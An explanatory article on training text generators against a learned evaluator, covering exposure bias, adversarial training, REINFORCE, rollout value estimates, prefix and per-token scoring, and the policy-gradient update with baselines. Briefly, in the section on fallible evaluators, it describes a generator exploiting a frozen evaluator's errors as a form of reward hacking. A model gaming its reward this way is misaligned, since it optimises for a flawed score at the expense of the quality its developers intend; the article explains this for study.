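# Training text generators with a learned evaluator as the reward

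## What does it mean to train a text generator against a learned evaluator?

A text generator writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers normally train it on example texts, called reference texts, by raising the probability it gives to each successive token. In training against a learned evaluator, a second model, called the evaluator or discriminator, reads a finished text and estimates the probability that it is a reference text rather than the generator's output. That estimate is the generator's reward, the number that training tries to raise. The evaluator learns to distinguish reference texts from the generator's output, so nobody has to write down what makes a text good.

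The method combines the older techniques of generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores for what it did without seeing the correct answer. Adversarial training alone can work for image generators, but text generators also need reinforcement learning because a token cannot change by a small amount.

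### Learning from reference texts alone

At each step a generator $G$ with parameters $\theta$ gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities depend on the prefix, the part of the text written so far. The probability of a whole text $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the steps:

$$G_\theta(Y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} G_\theta(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1})$$

Here $Y_{1:t-1}$ is the prefix, meaning the tokens before token $t$. To generate text, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the prefix, and repeats until it draws an end-of-text token.

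Likelihood training looks for the parameters that make the reference texts as probable as possible. In practice it maximises the log-probability, which is a sum of terms $\log G_\theta(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1})$, one for each token. If a reference text reads "good morning", the update raises the probability of "good" at the start and of "morning" after "good". Every token provides a training signal, and the generator does not need to generate any text during training.

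The prefixes in that sum all come from reference texts. When the generator writes on its own, the prefix is its own earlier output, including any mistakes. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) raises the concern that an early mistake leads the model into a situation that never occurred in training, where it makes more mistakes and the errors accumulate. Researchers call this exposure bias.

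Their remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes the two kinds of prefix. At each step, the procedure randomly feeds the network either the true previous token or one the network produced itself. The share of true tokens falls as training goes on. On a standard image-captioning dataset, this raised BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A network that always received its own tokens during training scored only 11.2.

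Scheduled sampling, which randomly replaces some true tokens with the network's own guesses during training, can teach the network wrong continuations. Suppose the reference texts are "thank you" and "good morning", equally common. If "good" in "good morning" is replaced with the network's guess "thank", the network learns to follow "thank" with "morning". *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) shows that, for sequences of two symbols, as the share of true tokens falls to zero, the model that does best on the training objective ignores the first symbol and picks the second by its overall frequency. Reference texts contain sensible continuations only of their own prefixes, so a generator that is to learn from its own prefixes needs something that can grade texts outside the reference set.

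Despite the many proposed remedies, researchers have not settled how much harm exposure bias does. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a likelihood-trained transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, prefixes of 20 to 60 words taken either from Wikipedia or from the model's own output. If errors pile up, the Wikipedia prefixes should have led to better continuations, and the gap should have widened as prefixes got longer. The gap stayed below one per cent on all five measures of quality and diversity, and it showed no clear growth. Continuations of real prefixes scored only 6 to 10 per cent higher on BLEU than continuations of real prefixes whose words had been shuffled, so the model was recovering even from scrambled text.

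Results are worse on tasks with one right answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had large language models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record held, the more often a model got its hundredth update wrong, even though the scoring did not penalise it for starting from a wrong total. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but they too got worse when it did. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering showed no such decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of the reinforcement learning, or because these models did not see their reasoning from earlier turns. Much of the difference between the two studies is probably due to the tasks, since an encyclopaedia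 article with an odd prefix can continue in many acceptable ways, while a sum has only one right answer.

Huszár also gave a reason to use evaluators that does not depend on exposure bias. Likelihood training penalises a model heavily for giving a reference text almost no probability, but only lightly for giving probability to texts that no one would write. A model too weak to match the references exactly will therefore spread its probability widely and produce some nonsense. Scoring the model's own samples instead penalises nonsense heavily and the omission of whole kinds of reference text only lightly.

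### The adversarial game

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, describes them as a game between two players, each with its own parameters and its own loss. The evaluator $D$ is an ordinary classifier. It receives equal numbers of reference texts, with target 1, and generated texts, with target 0, and training minimises its cross-entropy:

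$$J_D = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \text{references}}\big[\log D(Y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}\big[\log\big(1 - D(Y)\big)\big]$$

The first term grows when $D$ gives a reference text a low probability, and the second grows when $D$ gives a generated text a high probability. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Before the factor of one half is applied, a reference text that gets 0.5 adds 0.69, and one that gets 0.01 adds 4.6. In the simplest version of the game, the generator's loss is the negative of the evaluator's, so lowering one raises the other.

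For a given generator the best possible evaluator has a known form:

$$D^*(Y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(Y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(Y) + G_\theta(Y)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference texts. A text three times as probable among the references as in the generator's output gets 0.75. If the generator matches the references exactly, every text gets 0.5 and the game is over. The score is therefore relative: an excellent sentence that the generator writes far too often gets a low one.

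### Why the evaluator's gradient stops at a token

An image generator turns random numbers into pixel values. The evaluator's score is a smooth function of those values, so we can use calculus to find how the score would change if any one pixel were slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes these derivatives layer by layer, back through the evaluator and into the generator, to show how to adjust each of the generator's parameters.

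When the generator produces text, gradients from the evaluator's score can't pass back through the sampled words to the generator's parameters. Suppose a small generator starts with "thank" with probability 0.6 and "good" with probability 0.4, and it draws "thank". If a small parameter change raises 0.6 to 0.601, the drawn token almost certainly stays the same, so the evaluator receives the same text and gives the same score. There is no word between "thank" and "good" that the output could shift to slightly. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) states that gradients passed back through discrete data are always zero.

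That paper's solution is to replace the drawn token with a smooth approximation, a weighted blend of all the tokens in which one usually dominates. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, tested a variant that draws no token and passes on the full list of probabilities. Gradients flow again, but through mixtures of words that never occur in real text. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, describe a choice between smooth approximations, which give steadier gradients that are systematically off, and reinforcement learning, which gives noisy gradients that are right on average.

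### The score as a reward

Reinforcement learning keeps the tokens whole and looks at an average. The score of one drawn text does not vary smoothly with the parameters. The average score over everything the generator might write does, because the parameters decide how often each text turns up:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{Y} G_\theta(Y)\, D(Y)$$

In this method, the evaluator $D$ only has to return a number, as a human marker or a computer program could, so training does not require the derivative of $D$.

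The sum cannot be computed in practice, since a vocabulary of 5,700 words allows about $10^{75}$ texts of 20 words. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that a network can learn from samples instead. Under his REINFORCE rule, a network picks an action at random according to its own probabilities, receives a score, and shifts its parameters in proportion to that score to make the same action more likely. Williams proved that, on average, these shifts, now known as policy gradients, follow a direction that increases expected reward. He extended the rule to episodes of many steps with a single reward at the end, which covers the case of a text that is scored only when complete. In reinforcement learning terms, the generator is a policy, the prefix is the state, and the next token is the action.

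The first rewards for text were existing metrics. In 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues moved a translation model gradually from likelihood training to REINFORCE, with BLEU or the similar metric ROUGE as the reward. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) also trained for BLEU and added a network that predicts how much each candidate token will contribute to the score. These metrics need reference answers, and a model can easily score well on them without writing well. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues built a simple model that picks each word based on the previous four. It scored 20.67 on a version of BLEU, close to the training data's 20.73, but its sentences were very poor.

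Goodfellow's tutorial named REINFORCE as one of three ways to apply adversarial networks to text. In the same year, Lantao Yu and colleagues used REINFORCE to train SeqGAN, a recurrent network that received a learned evaluator's score for each finished text as its reward. *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017), from the same group as SeqGAN, calls the evaluator a learned reward function.

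Likelihood training is a special case of training on a reward. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues show that if a text's reward is $p_{\text{ref}}(Y)/G_\theta(Y)$, the average REINFORCE update is the likelihood update. With a finite set of reference texts, this reward is zero for every text outside the set, however good the text is. They conjectured that a learned evaluator would help because it can generalise, giving a sensible score to a sentence nobody has written before.

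### What a single token is worth

The reward belongs to a whole text, but the generator chooses tokens. The action value $Q$ connects the two. It is the expected final reward if the generator adds token $y$ to the prefix and then writes on as usual:

$$Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[D(Y) \mid \text{the text begins with } Y_{1:t-1},\, y\big]$$

The state value $V$ is the expected final reward from the prefix alone, before the generator has picked the next token. It averages $Q$ over the possible tokens, and the advantage $A$ is the difference:

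$$V(Y_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{y} G_\theta(y \mid Y_{1:t-1})\, Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y), \qquad A = Q - V$$

Bahdanau and colleagues define $Q$ and $V$ more generally, allowing rewards before the text is complete. When the only reward comes at the end, their definitions reduce to the ones given here.

After "thank", the small generator from before writes "you" or "morning" with equal probability, and after "good" it writes "morning" three times out of four. Suppose an evaluator scores the four possible texts as follows.

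| Text | Generator's probability | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| thank you | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.9 |
| thank morning | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.1 |
| good morning | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 0.8 |
| good you | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.2 |

For the second token, $Q$ is the score, because that token completes the text. After "thank", the state value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so "you" has an advantage of +0.4 and "morning" has an advantage of −0.4.

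For the first token, $Q$ averages over the possible continuations. It is 0.5 for "thank" and 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 for "good". The state value of the empty prefix is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.56, so the advantage is −0.06 for "thank" and +0.09 for "good".

So "thank" has a negative advantage even though the highest-scoring text begins with it, because this generator continues it badly half the time. If training later raises the probability of "you" after "thank" to 0.9, the action value of "thank" rises to 0.82 and its advantage becomes positive. Token values depend on how the generator currently writes, so each update makes the old values out of date.

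### A late score from a fallible judge

With four possible texts, $Q$ can be calculated directly. A real generator gets only one score for a whole sentence, which doesn't show which parts were good or bad. Semeniuta and colleagues call this feedback overly coarse, and Guo and colleagues blamed it for earlier systems reporting results only on texts of fewer than about 20 words. SeqGAN addresses this by completing each prefix several times at random and averaging the scores, a technique known as rollouts. Another problem is that an untrained generator writes such obviously bad text that the evaluator scores all of it near zero, which gives no direction for improvement. Most systems therefore start from a generator that has already had likelihood training.

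The evaluator can also be wrong. It is a classifier trained on a finite number of examples, and Goodfellow notes that it can overfit or underfit like any other. In the example above, "thank you" and "good morning" are equally common in the references and equally common in the generator's output, so a perfect evaluator would give both 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. The evaluator in the table scores "thank you" slightly higher, so a generator that maximises its average score against that table will end up writing only "thank you".

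Retraining the evaluator on the new output corrects the error but also changes the reward. A perfect evaluator would now give the overused "thank you" 0.33 and the missing "good morning" 1, so the reward would favor "good morning". Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe this as a moving reward signal and judge reinforcement learning on it very unstable, even with careful pre-training. Freezing the evaluator keeps the reward fixed but leaves the evaluator's mistakes for the generator to exploit, which is one form of reward hacking.

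## How is an unfinished text scored?

In *SeqGAN* (2016), Lantao Yu and colleagues used rollouts (random completions) to estimate the action value of each token in an unfinished text.

### The rollout estimate

The generator first writes a whole text of $T$ tokens. To estimate what the token $y_t$ was worth, the program then goes through four steps:

1. It keeps the prefix and the token $y_t$, and drops everything after them.
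2. A model called the rollout policy writes the missing $T - t$ tokens, drawing each at random from its own probabilities. It does this $N$ times from the same starting point.
3. The evaluator scores each of the $N$ finished texts.
4. The program averages the scores.

In symbols:

$$\hat{Q}(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(Y^{(n)}\big) & \text{if } t < T \\[2ex] D(Y) & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

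Each completed text $Y^{(n)}$ begins with the same $t$ tokens, and the rollout policy generates the rest. After the last token, there is nothing left to complete, so that token's value is the score of the text.

Suppose the generator has written "the cat" and gives "sat" and a second "the" a probability of 0.5 each. The program runs four rollouts from each of these two continuations.

| Token added to "the cat" | Scores of the four completed texts | Mean |
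|---|---|---|
| sat | 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.60 |
| the | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 |

The state value of "the cat" is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40, so "sat" has an advantage of +0.20 and "the" has an advantage of −0.20. One completion of "the cat sat" scored only 0.2, so a single rollout per token could easily have missed the difference. The advantages also depend on how likely the generator is to choose each token. If it chose "sat" nine times out of ten, the state value would be 0.56 and the advantages would be +0.04 for "sat" and −0.36 for "the".

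This example has rollouts for both candidates, but a real vocabulary has thousands of tokens, and programs normally run rollouts only from the token the generator actually chose. The state value can then come from the position before. Adding "cat" to "the" can only produce "the cat", so the action value of "cat" is also the state value of "the cat". The advantage of "sat" is the difference between two neighbouring averages:

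$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{Q}(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t) - \hat{Q}(Y_{1:t-2}, y_{t-1})$$

For the first token, the program subtracts the average score of texts written from scratch.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, calculated advantages from such differences for large language models solving maths problems. Their reward came from checking the final answer instead of from a learned evaluator, but the estimate works the same way. They used the extra completions only to estimate values, not for training. They also noted that text suits rollouts unusually well because feeding a prefix back into the model restores the situation at that point, whereas most reinforcement learning environments can restart only from the beginning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, cautions that a model rereading a prefix may not return to exactly the internal state it had when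 writing it. The estimate is then right on average only for completions restarted by rereading the prefix.

### Which model writes the completions

In SeqGAN's formula, the rollout policy can be a different model from the generator. *Judge the Judges* (2019), a study of product review generators, describes the two as identical in SeqGAN. *Reinforced Generative Adversarial Network for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes using a copy of the generator from a few updates earlier as the rollout policy, which made training on long texts more stable.

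A smaller model could also write the completions. Each rollout would take less compute, but the average would now estimate the reward when the smaller model finishes the text. In the "thank" and "good" example from the previous section, the generator's own completions gave "good" an action value of 0.65, against 0.5 for "thank". A cruder rollout policy that picked "morning" or "you" at random would give both words 0.5, leaving no reason to prefer "good". Running more rollouts would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the cruder policy's reward more precise. A weak rollout policy will tend to undervalue openings that are hard to continue, even if the generator could continue them well.

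In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained language models to solve maths problems and measured how much each reasoning step changed a second model's chance of reaching the right answer. They deliberately chose a second model different from the one being trained. A very strong second model is no use because it can solve the problem from almost any point, even after a step that only restates the question, so every step appears to make no difference. Steps also appear to make no difference with a very weak model, because it fails after all of them. The useful models succeed after good steps and fail after bad ones, and some of them are weaker than the model being trained.

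The choice of rollout policy can still do harm in SeqGAN. Setlur and colleagues added a second model's advantages to the ordinary reward for a right answer, so the model in training still had to reach right answers itself. They also trained a network to predict the advantages, which avoided running new rollouts for every step during training. Compared with a learned verifier that scored only whole solutions, the added signal raised accuracy by more than 6% and made training five to six times as sample-efficient.

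### What the rollouts cost

A rollout from position $t$ has to write $T - t$ tokens. With $N$ rollouts at every position except the last, the number of extra tokens is

$$N \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (T - t) = N \cdot \frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

A 20-token sentence with 16 rollouts per position requires 3,040 extra tokens, or 152 for every token in the sentence. The evaluator also has to score 304 completed texts. A 1,000-token text with 8 rollouts per position requires about 4 million extra tokens. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of extra tokens. The formula treats every completion as full-length, so texts that end early require fewer.

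Kazemnejad and colleagues report a speed of up to 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, 4 million tokens would take more than 13 minutes, and a training run needs many thousands of texts.

Rollouts were slow even for short replies. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained a chatbot with five rollouts per position, which they counted as 100 full texts for a 20-token reply. One batch of 128 examples took about a minute on one graphics processor. That was too slow for their amount of data, so they spread the sampling over eight processors.

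Continuations from early positions account for most of the computation because almost the whole text still has to be generated. The gap between early and late positions can be very large when each continuation also involves running other software. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) reports tests with AI agents that repair emulated computer networks. One processor-hour was enough for 618 continuations from late in a repair but only 17.8 from its first three turns.

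### Scoring by step or segment

The usual way to reduce this computation is to estimate values at fewer points. The program cuts the text into segments, runs rollouts only at the boundaries, and gives every token in a segment the same advantage, which is the value at the segment's end minus the value at its start. If a text of 1,000 tokens has ten equal segments, eight rollouts at each of the nine internal boundaries require 36,000 extra tokens instead of 4 million. But the generator no longer learns which token within a segment changed the value.

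For reasoning, scoring each step instead of each token often loses little. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a model's solution barely changed its chance of getting the answer right, and they estimated one advantage per step. Even with the extra sampling this required, their method matched the best accuracy of the other methods they tested in as little as a third of the time.

Segment boundaries can also be set without regard to the meaning of the text. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ends a segment either after a fixed number of tokens or after a fixed number of tokens to which the generator gave a low probability. The generator had real alternatives at those low-probability tokens, so the value is more likely to change there. The method can also apply a segment's advantage only to its low-probability tokens. For long solutions, it arranges the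 samples as a tree, with several continuations branching from each boundary. Each text then helps to estimate the value at every branching point it passes through, which saves much of the sampling. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the version for short solutions scored 6 to 12 percentage points higher than two standard methods, one that relies on a learned value network and one that gives all the tokens of a text the same advantage.

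A program can also choose which segments to test with rollouts. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model picks out a segment that may have decided the outcome, and rollouts from both ends of the segment test whether it did. The judge's opinion alone does not earn the segment any credit. Tokens outside the segment keep the advantage computed for the whole text.

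With fewer points to cover, a program can run more rollouts from each. In *ForkGRPO* (2026), the average error of the estimates fell from 0.29 with two rollouts to 0.07 with eight, but only to 0.06 with 16. Rollouts are still uncommon, however. According to a survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most reinforcement learning for language models gives every token in a text the same signal.

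### Why a prefix is not a short text

Scoring the prefix directly with the evaluator can misjudge its value, although it would take much less computation. An evaluator trained on complete sentences is likely to reject "the cat sat on the" because it breaks off in the middle of a phrase. The value of that prefix may still be high, because "mat" is an easy next word. Conversely, the evaluator may accept "The cat sat" as a complete sentence, but the prefix has a low value if the generator nearly always continues it with nonsense.

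Training the evaluator on prefixes solves the problem of broken-off sentences, but the score it gives a prefix is still not a value, meaning the expected score of the finished text. The best possible prefix evaluator has the same formula as the best possible evaluator of whole texts, with prefix probabilities in place of whole-text probabilities.

Half the reference texts in the earlier example begin with "thank", and the generator begins with it 60% of the time. "Thank" therefore gets a prefix score of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.45. If the generator then changes to always follow "thank" with "morning", the prefix score stays at 0.45, because the generator still begins with "thank" just as often. But the value of "thank", measured with a perfect evaluator of whole texts, falls from 0.31 to zero, because "thank morning" never occurs in the references.

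A prefix score depends on what the generator has written so far, while a value depends on what it will write next. A generator that learns only from prefix scores may therefore choose tokens that score well when it writes them but lead to a poor finished text.

### Evaluators trained on partial texts

Li and colleagues tried both this shortcut and rollouts. To explain why each word needs its own reward, they used the example of a chatbot that answers "what's your name" with "I don't know", where a person had answered "I am John". A single score for the whole reply would penalise all three words equally, but only "don't" and "know" should be penalised, since the human answer also begins with "I".

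To train their partial-text evaluator, Li and colleagues cut human and machine replies into prefixes and labelled each prefix by its source. Because prefixes of the same reply overlap and all contain its first word, the evaluator began to memorise the training examples, so they then drew only one random prefix from each reply. The resulting evaluator was much faster than rollouts but less accurate than one trained only on complete replies. They concluded that rollouts work better when training time matters less. Their partial-text reward also has the weakness described above, because each token's reward is the score of the prefix ending in that token and includes nothing that comes later.

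De Masson d'Autume and colleagues brought later tokens back into the calculation. Their system, ScratchGAN, has a recurrent evaluator that scores every prefix as it reads through the sentence once. Each token earns $r_t = 2D - 1$, which runs from −1 to 1, and its total return adds the rewards of the tokens after it:

$$R_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,s-t}\, r_s$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. If "thank" regularly leads to "morning", the low score for "thank morning" now also reduces the return for "thank". However, the generator now maximises a sum of prefix scores instead of the score of the finished text, which can favour a different text.

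Prefix scores also help at the start of training. Even when every full sentence from an untrained generator is obviously fake, the first few words of some sentences may look real and earn a reward. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues considered these frequent rewards essential for training a generator without first pretraining it by maximum likelihood.

Using an evaluator that scores every word takes much less time than using rollouts. *DP-GAN* (2018), which also uses such an evaluator, reports that the time needed grows with $T^2$ for rollouts and with $T$ for its own rewards.

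Semeniuta and colleagues compared three ways of scoring, using the same type of generator for each. They searched for good settings for each method, retrained the best version seven times and averaged the results. People rated the sentences from 1 to 5 for grammar and clarity. The researchers also trained a new language model on each system's output and tested how well it predicted real sentences, which it does less well if the output lacks variety.

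| What the evaluator scored | Human rating (higher is better) | Prediction of real sentences (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole text only | 3.49 | 94.6 |
| Every prefix, with later scores added | 3.27 | 80.7 |
| Rollouts | 2.78 | 106.6 |

Rollouts came last on both measures. The gap in human ratings between the other two methods is about as large as the variation between runs, but prefix scoring did clearly better on the second measure. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues, though the two studies used different tasks (dialogue and single sentences without a prompt) and different prefix rewards (only Semeniuta and colleagues added later scores). At the least, a rollout average that estimates the right quantity does not guarantee better text, because it includes the evaluator's mistakes and the noise from a limited number of completions.

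### A separate verdict on each token

An evaluator can also read the whole text and score each token separately. *MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) does this with a fill-in-the-blank task. The program deletes some words from a real text, and the generator fills the gaps from left to right, using the remaining words on both sides. For each filled-in token, the evaluator estimates the probability that it is the real one. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, and as in ScratchGAN, each token's return includes the discounted rewards of later tokens. A learned value network reduces the noise.

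Giving each token its own score shows much more precisely which words make a text look fake. If a generator writes a sentence that is perfect except for one absurd word, the whole sentence is recognisably fake, but only that word needs to change. MaskGAN can give that word a low score without lowering the scores of the words around it. It needs no rollouts, because its evaluator scores all the tokens of a completed text together.

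The evaluator also needs to receive information about which words came from the original. Fedus and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "the director director guided the series". Either "director" could be the generated word, since the original might have been "the associate director guided the series" or "the director expertly guided the series". When the original words were not marked as real, the evaluator gave both occurrences the same probability, and the generator was not penalized as it should have been. MaskGAN's evaluator therefore receives the text with its gaps alongside the completed version.

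That solution doesn't work when the program deletes the entire text, because no real words remain to show which of two clashing tokens is wrong. The generator then has to write from nothing, as in ordinary generation. Fedus and colleagues also considered scoring every word that could have filled a gap, which would make the updates less noisy. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the evaluator would need to produce 10,000 scores for each position.

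### Passing on more than a score

An evaluator condenses a text into a list of numbers, called features, before scoring it. LeakGAN, which Guo and colleagues built in 2017, gives the generator these features as well as the score. At every step, the generator receives the features $f_t$ of the text so far.

LeakGAN's generator consists of two recurrent networks, the manager and the worker. The manager turns the evaluator's features into a goal vector $g_t$, a direction in which the features should move over the next few tokens. The worker reads the latest word and calculates a row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. The generator combines these rows with the manager's recent goals to get the probability of each next word. Because the goals influence every word, even after training, LeakGAN still needs the evaluator's feature extractor to generate text.

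The two networks learn from different rewards. For the manager, training raises

$$\hat{Q}_t \cdot \cos\big(f_{t+c} - f_t,\; g_t\big)$$

Here $f_{t+c} - f_t$ is the change in the features over the next $c$ tokens. The cosine is 1 if the goal pointed in the same direction as this change and −1 if it pointed in the opposite direction. $\hat{Q}_t$ is the expected reward, so the manager learns to set goals that resemble the changes that led to high scores. The worker earns reward for moving the features in the direction of the goals. LeakGAN still uses rollouts to estimate $\hat{Q}_t$, so the leaked features add guidance but don't remove the computation that rollouts require.

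Semeniuta and colleagues tested the idea without the manager and worker, feeding the evaluator's internal state straight into an ordinary generator. This brought no improvement. Human raters gave 3.35 to generators without access to that state, 3.22 to those that combined it with their own, and 2.47 to those that relied on it alone. Semeniuta and colleagues suggested that LeakGAN's earlier success may have come from other parts of its training, which included alternating with likelihood training and rescaling the rewards by rank. Their version was much simpler than LeakGAN, so the result is stronger evidence against the leaked features alone than against the goals LeakGAN builds from them.

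### Judging slices of an argument

An evaluator that is itself a large language model can assess part of a text by reasoning about it. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) applies this to maths. It divides a solution into slices of similar length, each a complete piece of reasoning. A second language model judges whether each slice is sound and gives a short justification in a fixed format. These judgements supplement the reward for a correct final answer.

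Both models keep learning. The reasoning model receives reward for consistent steps that lead to the right answer. According to the abstract of *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, the evaluator receives reward for detecting errors correctly or for distinguishing between reasoning traces. The method needs no rollouts to score a slice, and a slice, unlike half a sentence, makes sense by itself. However, a language model must write several judgements for each solution, and the reward depends on how well that model follows the argument.

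A slice can be sound without being valuable, as when it correctly restates the question but brings the solution no closer. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may even need to write trivial, repetitive or incorrect steps on the way to a right answer, so they reward a step for how it changes the chance of success instead of for its correctness. In Generative Adversarial Reasoner, only the reward for the final answer reflects whether a sound step was also useful.

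## How do the scores change the generator?

Rollouts give each token in a text an estimated action value. The policy gradient turns these values into changes to the generator's parameters $\theta$ that raise the expected reward.

### From expected reward to an update

*SeqGAN* adapts a derivation that Sutton, McAllester and colleagues published in 1999 in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. It starts from the expected reward $J(\theta)$, which is the state value $V$ of the empty prefix, and uses two relations between values:

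$$V(Y_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{y_t} G_\theta(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1})\, Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t), \qquad Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t) = V(Y_{1:t})$$

The left equation defines $V$. The right one holds because adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix and earns no reward of its own.

Let $\nabla$ stand for the derivatives with respect to all the generator's parameters. The product rule gives

$$\nabla V(Y_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{y_t} \Big[\nabla G_\theta(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1})\, Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t) + G_\theta(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1})\, \nabla V(Y_{1:t})\Big]$$

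The term with $\nabla G_\theta$ is the effect of changing the next token's probability. The term with $\nabla V(Y_{1:t})$ is the same problem one token later, weighted by the probability of getting there. We can expand that term in the same way, and then the next one, until we reach the end of the text. Only the evaluator's score $D(Y)$ remains there, and its derivative is zero because the score of a given text does not depend on $\theta$. Adding up what is left gives

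$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{Y_{1:t-1} \sim G_\theta}\Big[\sum_{y} \nabla G_\theta(y \mid Y_{1:t-1})\, Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y)\Big]$$

The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary, but the program only has values for tokens the generator actually wrote. The log-derivative identity, $\nabla G = G\, \nabla \log G$, solves this. It puts the probability $G$ back in front of each term, so the sum becomes an average over tokens drawn from the generator:

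$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t)\, \nabla \log G_\theta(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1})\Big]$$

The program estimates this average from texts sampled from the generator, multiplies it by a small learning rate and adds the result to $\theta$. Likelihood training uses the same $\nabla \log G_\theta$ terms, but it computes them on reference texts instead of the generator's own and gives every token a weight of 1 instead of its value.

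The formula contains no derivative of $Q$, even though $Q$ changes whenever the generator does. The terms for later positions account for that change. If an update makes "you" more likely after "thank", the value of "thank" rises, and the term for the second token includes this gain.

The program keeps the evaluator fixed during this step. Otherwise, the easiest way to raise the reward would be to change the evaluator so that it gives every text a score of 1. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), which trains language models with a version of REINFORCE, also treats rewards as constants with respect to the generator's parameters. The evaluator will later learn from the generator's new texts, but the gradient doesn't account for this and only moves the generator towards texts that score well now.

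### One update after "the cat"

A generator's final layer produces a number $z$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$G(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Raising $z_a$ makes token $a$ more likely and every other token less likely. If the generator draws token $a$, the derivative of the log-probability of the drawn token with respect to $z_a$ is $1 - G(a)$. If it draws any other token, the derivative is $-G(a)$. Weighting these derivatives by $Q$ and averaging over the possible draws gives the gradient for token $a$ at this position:

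$$G(a)\,\big(Q(a) - V\big)$$

The gradient for each token is its probability times its advantage. In the earlier example, "sat" and "the" each had a probability of 0.5 after "the cat". Their action values were 0.60 and 0.20, and the state value was 0.40, so their advantages were +0.20 and −0.20. The gradient is 0.5 × 0.20 = +0.10 for "sat" and 0.5 × (−0.20) = −0.10 for "the", and each token's $z$ changes by its gradient times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, the probability of "sat" would rise from 0.50 to 0.55 and the expected score from 0.40 to 0.42.

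In practice, learning rates are much smaller, and training changes the network's shared parameters, not $z$ directly. An update after "the cat" therefore also affects what the generator writes after similar prefixes.

The generator learns rare tokens slowly under this rule. A token with a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of 0.5 has a gradient of only 0.0005, and the generator will sample it about once in a thousand tries. Policy gradients work much better for choosing between outputs the generator already writes than for finding new ones, which is another reason to start with likelihood training.

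### Subtracting a baseline

The +0.10 for "sat" is an average over both possible draws. A program that uses only one draw gets a different number, which depends on whether it first subtracts a baseline from the action value. The table gives the change in $z$ for "sat" before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Token drawn | No baseline | Baseline of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| sat | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| the | −0.10 | +0.10 |
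| Average | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Without a baseline, drawing "the" makes "the" more likely, even though it is the worse token, because its value of 0.20 is still positive. The average update is correct only because the update is larger when the generator draws "sat". With a baseline of 0.40, drawing either token makes "sat" more likely and "the" less likely.

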